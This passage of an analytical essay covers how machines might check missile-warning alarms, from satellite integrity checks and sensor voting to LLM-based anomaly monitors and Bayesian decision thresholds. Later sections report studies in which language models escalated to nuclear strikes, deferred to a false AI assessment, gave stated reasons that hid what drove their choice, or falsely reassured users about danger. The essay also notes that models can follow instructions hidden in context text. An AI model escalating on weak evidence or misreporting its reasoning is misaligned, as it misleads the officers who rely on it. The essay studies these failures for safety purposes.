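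However, the check is sometimes unavailable. Lee and Van Dyke calculated that even with all 24 satellites working, some places would go more than an hour and a half without enough well-placed satellites to identify and exclude a faulty one.

Lee and Van Dyke also considered a bank of filters, each designed for a particular fault, but preferred RAIM because "not every type of fault can be predicted". The filters were very good at catching the faults they were designed for, but gave no guarantee for any others. RAIM's guarantee holds whatever the fault looks like, which addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It needs no examples of past faults, but it must assume how many satellites fail at once.

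Conventional receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which compares positions calculated from different subsets of satellites, assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time. If somebody broadcast counterfeit signals for every satellite, all consistent with the same false position, every subset would agree and the check would pass.

A newer version, Advanced RAIM, will combine up to four satellite systems, including GPS and Europe's Galileo, and must withstand several faults at once, even one that affects a whole system. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026) explain in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* how a manufacturer would show that a receiver meets the limit of one failure in ten million hours. A direct test would take more than 300 million simulated hours. The draft standard makes faults about 800 times more common, which reduces the test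 to about 380,000 one-hour trials. A receiver that only just meets the requirement should fail about 32 of these trials, and one with twice the failure rate should fail about 63, so the pass mark is 45 failures.

This works because engineers can list the faults and estimate their rates, but nobody has such a list for everything that might look like a missile attack.

### Voting and shared causes

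A simpler way to use extra sensors is to take a majority vote among them. If three sensors measure the same thing and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million.

Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance of an event that misleads all three. The vote will then fail about once in 10,000 times, over 30 times the rate from the first calculation. Adding more sensors of the same type would barely lower that rate.

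The solar storm of 1967 swamped the radars in Alaska, Greenland and England at the same time, so all three would have agreed in a vote. In June 1980, screens at both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed missiles, but the two displays were not independent evidence because one multiplexer had prepared both sets of messages.

Dual phenomenology uses sensors based on different physics because they share fewer causes of error. The software that compares their readings can still be a weak point, as a 2008 airliner accident showed.

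### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Its flight computers relied on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers respond to a high reading by lowering the nose.

Three separate units supplied the angle. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, explains that the computers normally checked all three values for consistency and used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the current readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

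This was a sensible defence against a brief spike or a unit that failed and stayed wrong. But that day the first unit produced repeated spikes, some of them 1.2 seconds apart. One spike triggered the remembered value, and another got through because it came just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers pitched the aircraft down two minutes after the spikes began.

The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

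The captain had already noticed that the airspeed and altitude on his display were fluctuating. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. His comparison of instruments worked, but it didn't affect how the computers used the angle of attack. When the nose dropped, he pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds.

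The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably been attaching one quantity's value to another's label. The unit sent the resulting airspeed and angle-of-attack values as valid data. Its built-in tests weren't designed to detect this, and investigators never established what triggered it. They knew of only three occurrences in 128 million hours of operation.

Airbus did not find the weakness in the 1.2-second rule through its peer reviews, safety assessment or simulations. The weakness had caused no other known accident in 28 million flight hours, so the ATSB judged that the design met the certification limit for a failure of this severity. A system can therefore meet its required failure rate and still respond badly to an input that nobody thought of.

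The aircraft had enough information to reject the spikes. Suppose the three units had reported 50, 2 and 2 degrees. The average of the first two is 26, but the middle value is 2. Taking the middle value would have handled one bad unit whenever its spikes came, though it would have failed if two units had gone wrong in the same way. According to a safety notice from the ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the rule so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect the result. Like RAIM, the new rule relies on a limit to how many sources are wrong, whatever the error looks like.

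### A sensor that falls silent on purpose

The methods above check data after they arrive. Radar, sonar and other active sensors can also test whether a signal is real, because they emit the energy that they later measure. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a system that uses such a test to detect false signals from an attacker. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Real reflections should then stop too, so any signal that remains must come from another source.

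An attacker who notices the silence can also stop transmitting, but not instantly, because coils, lamps and transmitters take time to switch off. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, which can hide the attacker's signal. In one example, the false signal disappeared in 2 milliseconds, while the sensor's took about 35. PyCRA therefore predicts how the sensor's signal should fade and runs a residual test on what remains after removing it.

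The researchers ran more than 30 detection experiments with PyCRA on a wheel-speed sensor like those in anti-lock brakes, using a toothed ring from a Mazda and an extra coil as the attacker. At 10,000 samples per second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers that took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 samples per second, that minimum fell to between 100 and 200 microseconds. More than 90 further experiments tested whether the sensor could identify which of the frequencies it received was false and so keep reporting the true speed. This usually took 10 to 15 milliseconds.

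Shoukry and colleagues argue that these times are short enough, because the commercially available coils that could carry out such an attack need much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off. But an attacker with faster equipment could switch off between two of the sensor's samples. A vehicle that needs constant readings can also lose control if the silences are too long or too frequent. Later researchers have proposed varying the direction of the beam as well as the timing.

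A missile warning radar could have identified the Moon as the source of its echoes by pausing transmission and timing how long the echoes kept arriving, since the Moon's continue far longer than a missile's. The captain at Thule did a manual version of this test with the transmitter, and a computer could have added the timing. The antenna would have had to be facing the Moon when the echoes came back.

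The Soviet satellites of 1983 couldn't have used this method, because their sensors only received infrared light and emitted nothing that could be switched off to test where the light came from.

### Learning how sensors should agree

In a power station or chemical plant, hundreds of sensors measure parts of the same process, and few engineers could write down every relationship between them. A learned detector can estimate those relationships from recordings of normal operation.

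In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on a loop of hot liquid sodium at Argonne National Laboratory. The loop reproduces parts of a reactor without nuclear fuel. The researchers took a month of recordings from 214 sensors and control settings and altered copies of the data to imitate 15 kinds of attack at five strengths. They ran four detectors on each combination, for a total of 300 experiments.

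The best detector, which looked for abrupt changes, had an average AUROC of 0.785. A neural network that learned sequences of readings reached 0.636, a detector that checked relationships between pairs of sensors 0.621, and a reconstruction model 0.580. Attacks that broke physical relationships in the data were easy to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.903, but attacks that replayed old recordings as live data were harder to detect, averaging 0.643.

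These averages say little about how a detector would perform in a control room, because they cover thresholds that no operator would choose. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, returned to the sodium loop with 11 detectors and limited each to false alarms on 0.1 percent of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that checks every 30 seconds. He ran the same kinds of disturbance on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The table gives the share of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each type:

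| Disturbance | Relationship checks, real loop | Older statistics, real loop | Relationship checks, simulator | Older statistics, simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors drift and drop out | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linked readings move together plausibly | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flow readings oscillate | 0% | 6% | 84% | 100% |
| Readings lose precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
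| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The relationship checks did very well on the simulator but caught very little on the real loop. The gap may not be due to simulation alone, since the two plants also differ in other ways. Checking relationships can still work, as principal component analysis, an older method that also learns how readings move together, did well. But the results are a good reason not to trust a detector that engineers have tested only on simulated data.

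The detector of abrupt changes, the best method in 2025, failed when an attack froze sensors at a fixed value. It gave the frozen sensors lower suspicion scores than healthy ones, because a healthy sensor always fluctuates a little. Principal component analysis detected the same attack perfectly. Blakely found that the change detector also missed a constant offset, since it leaves the differences between successive readings the same.

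None of the 11 detectors caught the replayed data at that alarm limit. Replayed readings come from real sensors and have the right relationships with each other. The loop was also in a steady state nearly all the time, so the readings were similar from one hour to the next.

Replayed sensor data are easier to catch when a plant's state keeps changing. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), Dahm, Theos and colleagues trained neural networks to predict eight signals from Purdue University's research reactor, including during startup, power changes and shutdown. A test on the differences between predicted and reported values detected replayed data with over 93 percent accuracy and under 1 percent false positives. The replayed readings presumably stood out because they didn't follow from what the reactor had just been doing.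 A replay that started from a matching state would be harder to catch, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect false data that closely match the expected values.

They also cite a proof that, in a steady linear system, a test based on d² eventually raises no more alarms during a replay than during normal operation. One remedy is to make small random changes to the plant's controls and check that the sensor readings respond, because an old recording won't. This resembles PyCRA's silences, and it makes the plant slightly harder to control. A missile warning centre can't do this because it doesn't control what it is watching.

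### Checking where the data came from

If a message's content can't reveal a replay or a good simulation, the system has to check where the message came from. With a message authentication code, the sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to calculate a tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the tag. Unlike the checksum that NORAD added in 1980, which anyone can calculate, a valid tag can only be produced with the key. The message also needs a counter or a fresh random number from the receiver; otherwise, an old message would still carry a valid tag.

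Where the system adds the tag matters as much as how. If NORAD's computers had tagged their finished summaries in November 1979, they would have given the simulated raid a valid tag. If the satellites and radars had instead tagged their own reports, and the display had rejected any missile without a tagged report, it would have blocked the simulated raid, provided the test system didn't have the sensors' keys. It would also have blocked the random 2s of June 1980, because no sensor had reported those missiles.

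The rule wouldn't have stopped the errors of March 1980, because the test data entered at a radar site and in the satellite network, so the stations' tags would have been genuine. Catching these errors requires a label that says whether data are live or simulated, preferably one that doesn't depend on someone setting a switch correctly. One way is to give the simulator a different key from the sensor, so that simulated data can never pass as live.

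Aircraft equipment already labels the values it sends with their status. The ATSB lists four labels: normal operation, functional test, no computed data and failure warning. A computer can ignore any value labelled as a test. But on flight 72 the false angles were labelled as valid, because the faulty unit supplied both the angles and their labels.

Authentication also starts only after the measurement is made, so it can't protect the measurement itself. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that nothing can authenticate the step in which a sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Computers misinterpreted the echoes from the Moon, the sunlight on the clouds and the radar track of the research rocket, but all three were live data from working sensors and would have carried valid tags.

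### The cues in the four main incidents

These methods could reproduce at least one cue from each of the four incidents, but only if engineers had supplied the right information beforehand.

| Incident | What a machine could check | What it would need in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, 1960 | Do echoes outlast a short silence? Does the range change as a missile's would? | The longest possible delay of a missile's echo; the paths missiles can follow |
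| Simulated raid, 1979 | Is there an authenticated sensor report behind each missile? | Keys for the live sensors; what each sensor should detect in an attack |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Does the bright spot move like a missile? Does a second satellite see it from another angle? | How missiles accelerate; when each satellite has a clear view |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Do the engines burn for as long as a Trident's? | Burn times for known missiles and rockets |

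To use a lack of detections as evidence, a machine needs to know the probability, P(t), that each sensor would have detected a real attack by that time. If a sensor has detected nothing and rarely raises false alarms, the machine should multiply the odds of an attack by about 1 − P(t). For example, if a working satellite would have detected 95 percent of attacks by now but has detected nothing, the odds fall to a twentieth of what they were. In Petrov's first five minutes, P(t) was practically zero for the ordinary ground radars, so a computer using this rule wouldn't have counted their lack of detections as evidence. Someone would have to update the computer's values of P(t) when equipment failed.

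Checking how the bright spot moved might have helped reveal the 1983 false alarm sooner. After a minute, a missile that gains speed at 20 metres per second every second is 36 km from its starting point, while a cloud drifting at 30 metres per second has moved less than 2 km. But if sunlight caught one cloud after another, the bright spot could have seemed to move much faster than the clouds, and it isn't clear that the Soviet satellites could follow a spot precisely enough to tell the difference.

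In 1995, the useful evidence came when the rocket's last engine stopped after less than 19 seconds. Suppose a program had predicted that a Trident would keep gaining 50 metres per second every second. Ten seconds after the engine stopped, the rocket would have been 500 metres per second slower than predicted. With a standard deviation of 100 metres per second, d² is 25, which is enough to reject a normally working Trident, but not a Trident whose engine had failed or a new weapon that wasn't in the library.

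## Can a machine supply the background knowledge that people used?

Knowing that the 1995 rocket didn't fly like a Trident would not have been enough to identify it. The Norwegian launch notice could have identified it, but launch notices don't come from sensors. Sensors also couldn't have detected that Khrushchev was in New York in 1960, or that Petrov's briefings had led him to expect a massive attack.

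Some of this background knowledge is general and changes slowly, such as how a first strike is supposed to work. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has learned a lot of it. But its training data won't include where a leader is today or which launches are due this week, so someone has to put those facts in its context, the material it receives along with the question.

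Most of the research on using such models as monitors concerns cars and robots.

### From a scene to a verdict

An early version comes from Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. One of their examples is a car that brakes hard on a highway after passing a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The camera works and the sign is familiar. The car lacks the knowledge that a sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic. Their monitor has three steps:

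1. An object detector lists what is in the camera image, such as a car, a billboard and a stop sign.
2. A program inserts the list into a prepared question about whether anything in the scene could confuse the vehicle.
3. The language model reasons through the list and gives a verdict.

In simulated driving, the monitor warned of most failures, and Elhafsi and colleagues found that its explanations generally agreed with human reasoning. But the language model can only use what the detector passes on, so it can't distinguish a stop sign pictured on a billboard from a real one if the detector lists the sign but not the billboard.

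The detector can also supply knowledge that the language model is meant to provide. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 real scenes that automated vehicles had failed to handle, including a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. Its detector had a list of ordinary road objects and a second list with phrases such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The second list describes the test cases, as if a detector in 1983 had already had a label for sunlight on high clouds. A detector that finds a match has therefore nearly solved the problem before the language model starts.

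Vision-language models avoid this step because they take images as well as text. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that these models are more reliable when they describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the surroundings before judging the scene.

In a November 2026 test, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, to judge whether a car had reacted properly to an odd scene (*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*). The model first receives a short video clip that ends before the car has finished reacting, and selects what a good driver would do: continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a sentence describing what the car did and compares the two. In one clip, the model identified a stop sign as part of a painted billboard and selected "continue". The car had braked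 from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the model labelled the reaction an "anomaly".

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was right 83 percent of the time. It caught 77 percent of the wrong reactions and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the correct ones. When the same model judged each clip in one step, it caught only 54 percent of the wrong reactions, but its false alarm rate was lower, at 7 percent.

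In a second run, where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the model caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases where the car ignored a real hazard. The prompt included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which may have helped with the needless reactions. A missile warning monitor with this bias would be good at identifying false alarms but poor at recognising a real attack that looked strange.

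### Preparing the answers in advance

In that second run, the median verdict took 47 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip. That is far too slow for a car, so several groups do the slow reasoning beforehand.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast stage and a slow one. The fast stage turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for observations with similar meanings, and compares it with embeddings from earlier safe operation. If the new embedding is too far from all the earlier ones, a slower language model determines how to respond. The fast stage detected failures better than GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. This stage resembles the nearest-neighbour score, but its embeddings come from a model trained on far more than road scenes.

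Ronecker and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images as input, against methods based on image embeddings. GPT-4o caught 33 percent of the anomalies in their simulated road scenes, with false alarms on 3 percent of normal frames. Their best embedding method, which compared whole objects instead of image patches, caught 44 percent, with 17 percent false alarms. GPT-4o did well with an elephant or a robot on the road but caught only 12 percent of the stop signs on billboards, and the best embedding method caught 17 percent. In a scene with traffic lights on an unfamiliar make of truck, one version flagged the truck but not the lights, so it was responding to the new make of truck and not to the odd combination.

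FORTRESS, a system for robots, stores descriptions of danger as well as of safety. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, start with about ten general ways for things to go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". People can write this list, or a language model can generate it from a description or picture of the place. An embedding model then measures how far each known safe description, x, is from each failure description, m:

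d(x, m) = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their embeddings. FORTRESS uses these distances to set a threshold for each failure, so that nearly all the safe descriptions are further away than the threshold. When an alarm comes, it flags any new description that is closer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for "worker injury" is a distance of 0.45. The check passes a ladder whose distance from "worker injury" is 0.60 but flags a person on a ladder at 0.35, even though the robot has never seen anyone fall. On a drone, this check took about 0.01 seconds. Asking a large model for the list of failures took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model, but the drone could do that earlier in the flight.

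The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous descriptions flagged and the share of safe ones passed. The first three rows show FORTRESS with different embedding models. In the last three, a language model judged each description directly.

| Model | Boat | Car | Walking robot | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
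| FORTRESS, OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The best FORTRESS scores of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.90 each come from a different embedding model, and an engineer has to choose one before knowing which will do best. On average, only Voyage AI's model beat o3-mini, by a small margin. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

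GPT-4o flagged every dangerous car description, but also 77 percent of the safe ones. In Ronecker and colleagues' tests, though, it missed two thirds of the anomalies and almost never raised a false alarm. The first task was to judge danger from a text, and the second was to find anomalies in an image. A language model asked for a verdict has no fixed threshold, so its balance between false alarms and misses can change with the question.

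Speed matters less in missile warning than in driving. Petrov took several minutes to decide, so a warning centre could wait 47 seconds for a large model. It could also keep a prepared list, but the list would mostly contain innocent explanations, such as "bright natural light" or "exercise data". FORTRESS becomes more cautious when a description is too close to its list, whereas a warning centre that dismissed alarms on that basis would become less cautious, and a loose match could hide an attack.

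### One rocket, with and without the notice

The 1995 rocket shows how a missing document could change a verdict. Suppose a program gives a language model a summary of the radar track. It describes one rocket from northern Norway whose closest library match is a Trident. The last engine burn lasted under 19 seconds, and the rocket is now 200 km north of the launch site and moving away from Russia. The satellites have detected no launches from the American missile fields. The model's task is to identify what the rocket probably is and what would settle the question.

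General knowledge already gives reasons to doubt an attack, since a war is unlikely to start with a single missile heading north. But a weapon meant to blind the radars could fly the same path, so a sound verdict would be "unidentified rocket, attack unlikely but not excluded".

With the Norwegian letter in its context, the model could compare the announced launch site, date and direction with those of the detected launch, and all three match. It could also check whether the track leads to the impact areas given in the letter. Its verdict should then become "probably the announced research rocket".

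The notice's value as evidence depends on how often a missile would match it by chance. The notice covered 189 hours, about 2.2 percent of a year. If one in ten missiles fired from that area would also fit the announced path, an unrelated missile would match the notice about 0.22 percent of the time. If 95 percent of research launches have a matching notice on file, finding one multiplies the odds that this is a research rocket by 0.95/0.00216, or about 440.

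If the model finds no notice, the effect depends on what it could have searched:

| What the model knows | Odds of a research rocket |
| --- | --- |
| A notice matches the track | Multiplied by about 440 |
| The file is complete and has no matching notice | Divided by about 20 |
| The file receives only half of all notices and has no match | Roughly halved |
| Nobody has given the model access to the file | Unchanged |

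The model's context has to distinguish "no notice exists" from "nobody looked for one". In 1995 the notice existed but probably never reached the radar crew, so a model with the same information as the crew should have treated the lack of a notice as weak evidence.

An experiment with weather warnings suggests that a model may not make this distinction by itself. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had issued an alert, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise people at each location. With the alerts in its context, the model never denied the danger. Without them, it described conditions as calm or free of threat in 38 percent of cases. Telling the model that it couldn't see live alerts, and that it should say so, didn't help. The rate was then 45 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, and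 only 12 of the 69 answers mainly told people that the model couldn't see live alerts.

The alerts didn't guarantee good advice either. On 32 quiet days with no alert, a model given the empty alert list still reported some level of danger 87.5 percent of the time under a neutral prompt. Under the developer's own prompt, which included an instruction not to invent urgency, it never reported danger. Fadurudeen built the system and was the only person to label the answers about false reassurance, using categories chosen after a first look at the results, so the large gaps are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

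Test data got into this collection too, as it had at NORAD in November 1979. An early version included ten tsunami warnings, all of which were test broadcasts. They were labeled as tests, but the software hadn't checked the label.

Giving a model the right reference material can help a great deal when the problem is already known. In *Fail-RAG*, Salvi and Hu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older vision-language model, stored pictures of robot failures that resembled the camera's view, and its accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points on average. However, the test pictures showed the same kinds of failure as the stored ones, so the gain doesn't show that the model would recognise a new kind.

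### When the background is wrong, or an enemy supplies it

The factor of 440 is correct only if any match between a missile and the notice is accidental. But an attacker could read the notice and launch during the announced hours, or announce a research flight that doesn't exist. If there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker would do either, the factor falls to about 9.

Other reassuring cues have the same weakness. If a monitor dismissed warnings whenever the enemy's leader was abroad, the enemy could send its leader abroad before attacking. If it dismissed small attacks, the enemy could start with a few missiles aimed at radars or command posts. Burn times and echo delays are better evidence because physics limits how far an attacker can change them. A launch notice also puts an outsider's text into the model's context, and language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in such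 text.

Background knowledge can mislead a model even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) cites a test in which vision-language models did about as well on driving questions without the picture as with it, because they relied on what is usually true of roads. A model could likewise conclude that a lone missile is probably a false alarm without using any of the track data, and it would usually be right.

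Relying on what is usually true is risky in a nuclear crisis. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that there is little data from such crises to train on, and that peacetime data may not resemble crisis data.

### Do language models question a false warning?

The closest test comes from an undergraduate thesis by Tao, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*. People and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Some participants also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a military AI system. The system was reliable in the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the system gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

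| Participants | Struck first without the AI assessment | Struck first with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 runs | 4 of 10 runs |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |

The models often followed the warning when the evidence they had didn't support it. GPT-3.5's result is too large to be luck, but chance would produce a gap like GPT-4's about 9 percent of the time. Both models are several generations old, and Tao didn't test other wordings. Some trust in the system was reasonable, since it had been right four times. Among people who had earlier seen it make one bad mistake, only 9.1 percent struck first.

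More recent studies test newer models, but they measure how readily the models escalate, not whether the models treat a sensor reading as possibly wrong. The studies do show how much the wording matters.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 76 escalation scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and posed each version five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

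Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.2 for GPT-5.2. Which country they advised made a bigger difference. The average rate across the models was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This difference may not be an error, since countries have different nuclear policies. Jensen and colleagues didn't include "request more information" as an option, which may be the best choice for an officer facing a doubtful warning.

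Even the language a model reasons in can change its answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which their side could destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched the strike in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In another test, with the prompt in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the models launched nearly every time in every language. The prompt said that the models' leaders expected them to win and presented the strike as free of risk, so the rates don't reliably indicate what the models would advise in a real situation. The differences between languages are still worrying because the facts of the game were the same.

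A deadline can have a similar effect, and a missile warning always comes with one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 crisis games. GPT-5.2 was passive and won none of its games without a time limit, but it escalated and won 75 percent of those with one. The models threatened nuclear strikes in nearly every game, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

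Payne's games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent had to work out whether the escalation was deliberate. This is close to the problem of a false warning, except that the escalation really happened in the game.

These games matter even if no government lets a language model launch weapons. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A model's summary of a warning could influence an officer much as the AI assessment influenced Tao's participants.

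### Testing a model that knows how the story ended

Asking a current model to interpret the five missiles on Petrov's screen would be an unreliable test, because his reasoning is widely published. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) and Messmer's article, for example, both recount how he judged the alarm. A model that gives the same reasons may be reproducing them from its training data. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination.

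Changing the names and dates wouldn't be enough, because the five missiles and the new satellite system would still identify the story. The four famous cases were also all false alarms, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would get every one right but miss every real attack.

A better test would use pairs of invented incidents that differ in one important fact. In one version, a second satellite with a clear view from another angle detects nothing. In the other, it detects the same launches, and the radars then pick up the missiles. A model that reasons from the evidence should change its verdict between versions, while one that is recalling the Petrov incident might not.

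Another way is to use events that happened after the model's training. Fadurudeen's weather alerts date from October 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already been in use for months, so its training data couldn't have covered them. Missile warning has few new incidents, and governments keep most of the data secret.

The driving tests may have the same problem. Loukas and colleagues chose failures that were already public, and 42 of Adejumo and colleagues' 112 scenario types come from documented incidents. By late 2026, a model could have read many descriptions of stop signs on billboards.

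A working monitor can usefully rely on memory. A model that has read about the Moon alarm could recognise another one, which the designers of BMEWS had not prepared their system to do. But success on a remembered case is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A language model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its verdict. In five of the nine runs where GPT-3.5 struck first after seeing the false assessment, it didn't mention the assessment and wrote that the warning indicators looked dangerous. Yet it had never struck first when given only those indicators, so the assessment must have made the difference. An officer reading the explanation would have thought that the raw data supported an attack.

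A model's words sometimes match its decision. In Touchent's English game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral language and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. But the model produces the reasoning and the decision together, so, as Touchent also notes, this doesn't show that the moral argument caused the restraint.

Adejumo and colleagues' two-step method makes part of the process easier to check. The model must state an expected action before it sees the description of what the car did, and then it applies a fixed rule to reach a verdict. In the 181 clips where the expectation was acceptable, the model applied the rule correctly 180 times. Someone can therefore trace a wrong verdict to a wrong expectation, although the reason the model gives for that expectation could still be misleading.

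The launch notice allows a more direct test. If the model writes that the rocket is harmless because of the notice, an engineer can remove the notice and ask the same question again. If the verdict stays the same, the model didn't need the notice to reach it. If the verdict changes, the engineer still has to repeat both versions many times, because a model that gives different answers to identical prompts could have changed its verdict anyway.

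## How certain must a warning be, and what should a system do while it is unsure?

A launch notice, a second satellite or a residual test can make an attack look more or less likely, but none of them settles the question alone. How much evidence a warning centre needs depends partly on how many alarms it gets. Hart and Goldwater give the American figures for 18 months:

| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
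| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held almost seven routine conferences a day on average, and the daily rate nearly tripled from 1979 to 1980. The 147 possible threats averaged 98 a year.

Assume that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. Nobody knows the true figure. An average year would then bring 98 false alarms and a thousandth of an attack, so the odds that a given alarm is real are 1 to 98,000. Evidence changes these odds according to Bayes' rule:

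odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | false alarm)

A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. To reach that from starting odds of 1 to 98,000, the officers need evidence that is 9 × 98,000 = 882,000 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm.

Two checks can provide that much if their errors are independent. In the table below, each check confirms every real attack, and the first wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000.

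| Checks that confirm the attack | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.001% |
| The first | 1,000 | 1% |
| The first, plus one that passes half of what fooled it | 2,000 | 2% |
| The first, plus an independent one that passes one false alarm in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 91% |

A second check that shares half of the first one's errors is nearly worthless, like a second screen fed by the same faulty multiplexer.

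To establish that two checks fail independently, engineers have to show that whatever causes an error in an infrared sensor can't also cause one in a radar or the computer behind it. A warning centre can't establish this by counting its own alarms, because at 98 a year it would take about 10,000 years to collect the million needed to see both checks fail together once.

Requiring both checks to agree also increases misses. If each check independently confirms 90 percent of real attacks, the pair will confirm 81 percent and miss the other 19 percent.

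In a crisis, the same evidence makes an attack look much more likely. If the chance of an attack this week is one in 100 and the week brings the usual two or so alarms, the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 190 before any check. The first check would raise the probability to 84 percent, compared with 1 percent in peacetime. The equipment would be no more reliable, and a crisis might well produce extra false alarms. An officer who overestimated the danger of war could therefore be nearly sure of an attack on weak evidence.

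### How much certainty each action needs

How probable an attack must be before anyone acts depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and M the harm that acting would prevent in a real attack. If the probability of an attack is p, acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

With invented costs, three possible responses need very different amounts of evidence:

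| Action | F : M | Probability needed | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start the bombers' engines | 1 : 100,000 | 0.001% | Any alarm |
| Send the bombers into the air | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | 98 times likelier in an attack |
| Launch missiles | 9 : 1 | 90% | 882,000 times likelier in an attack |

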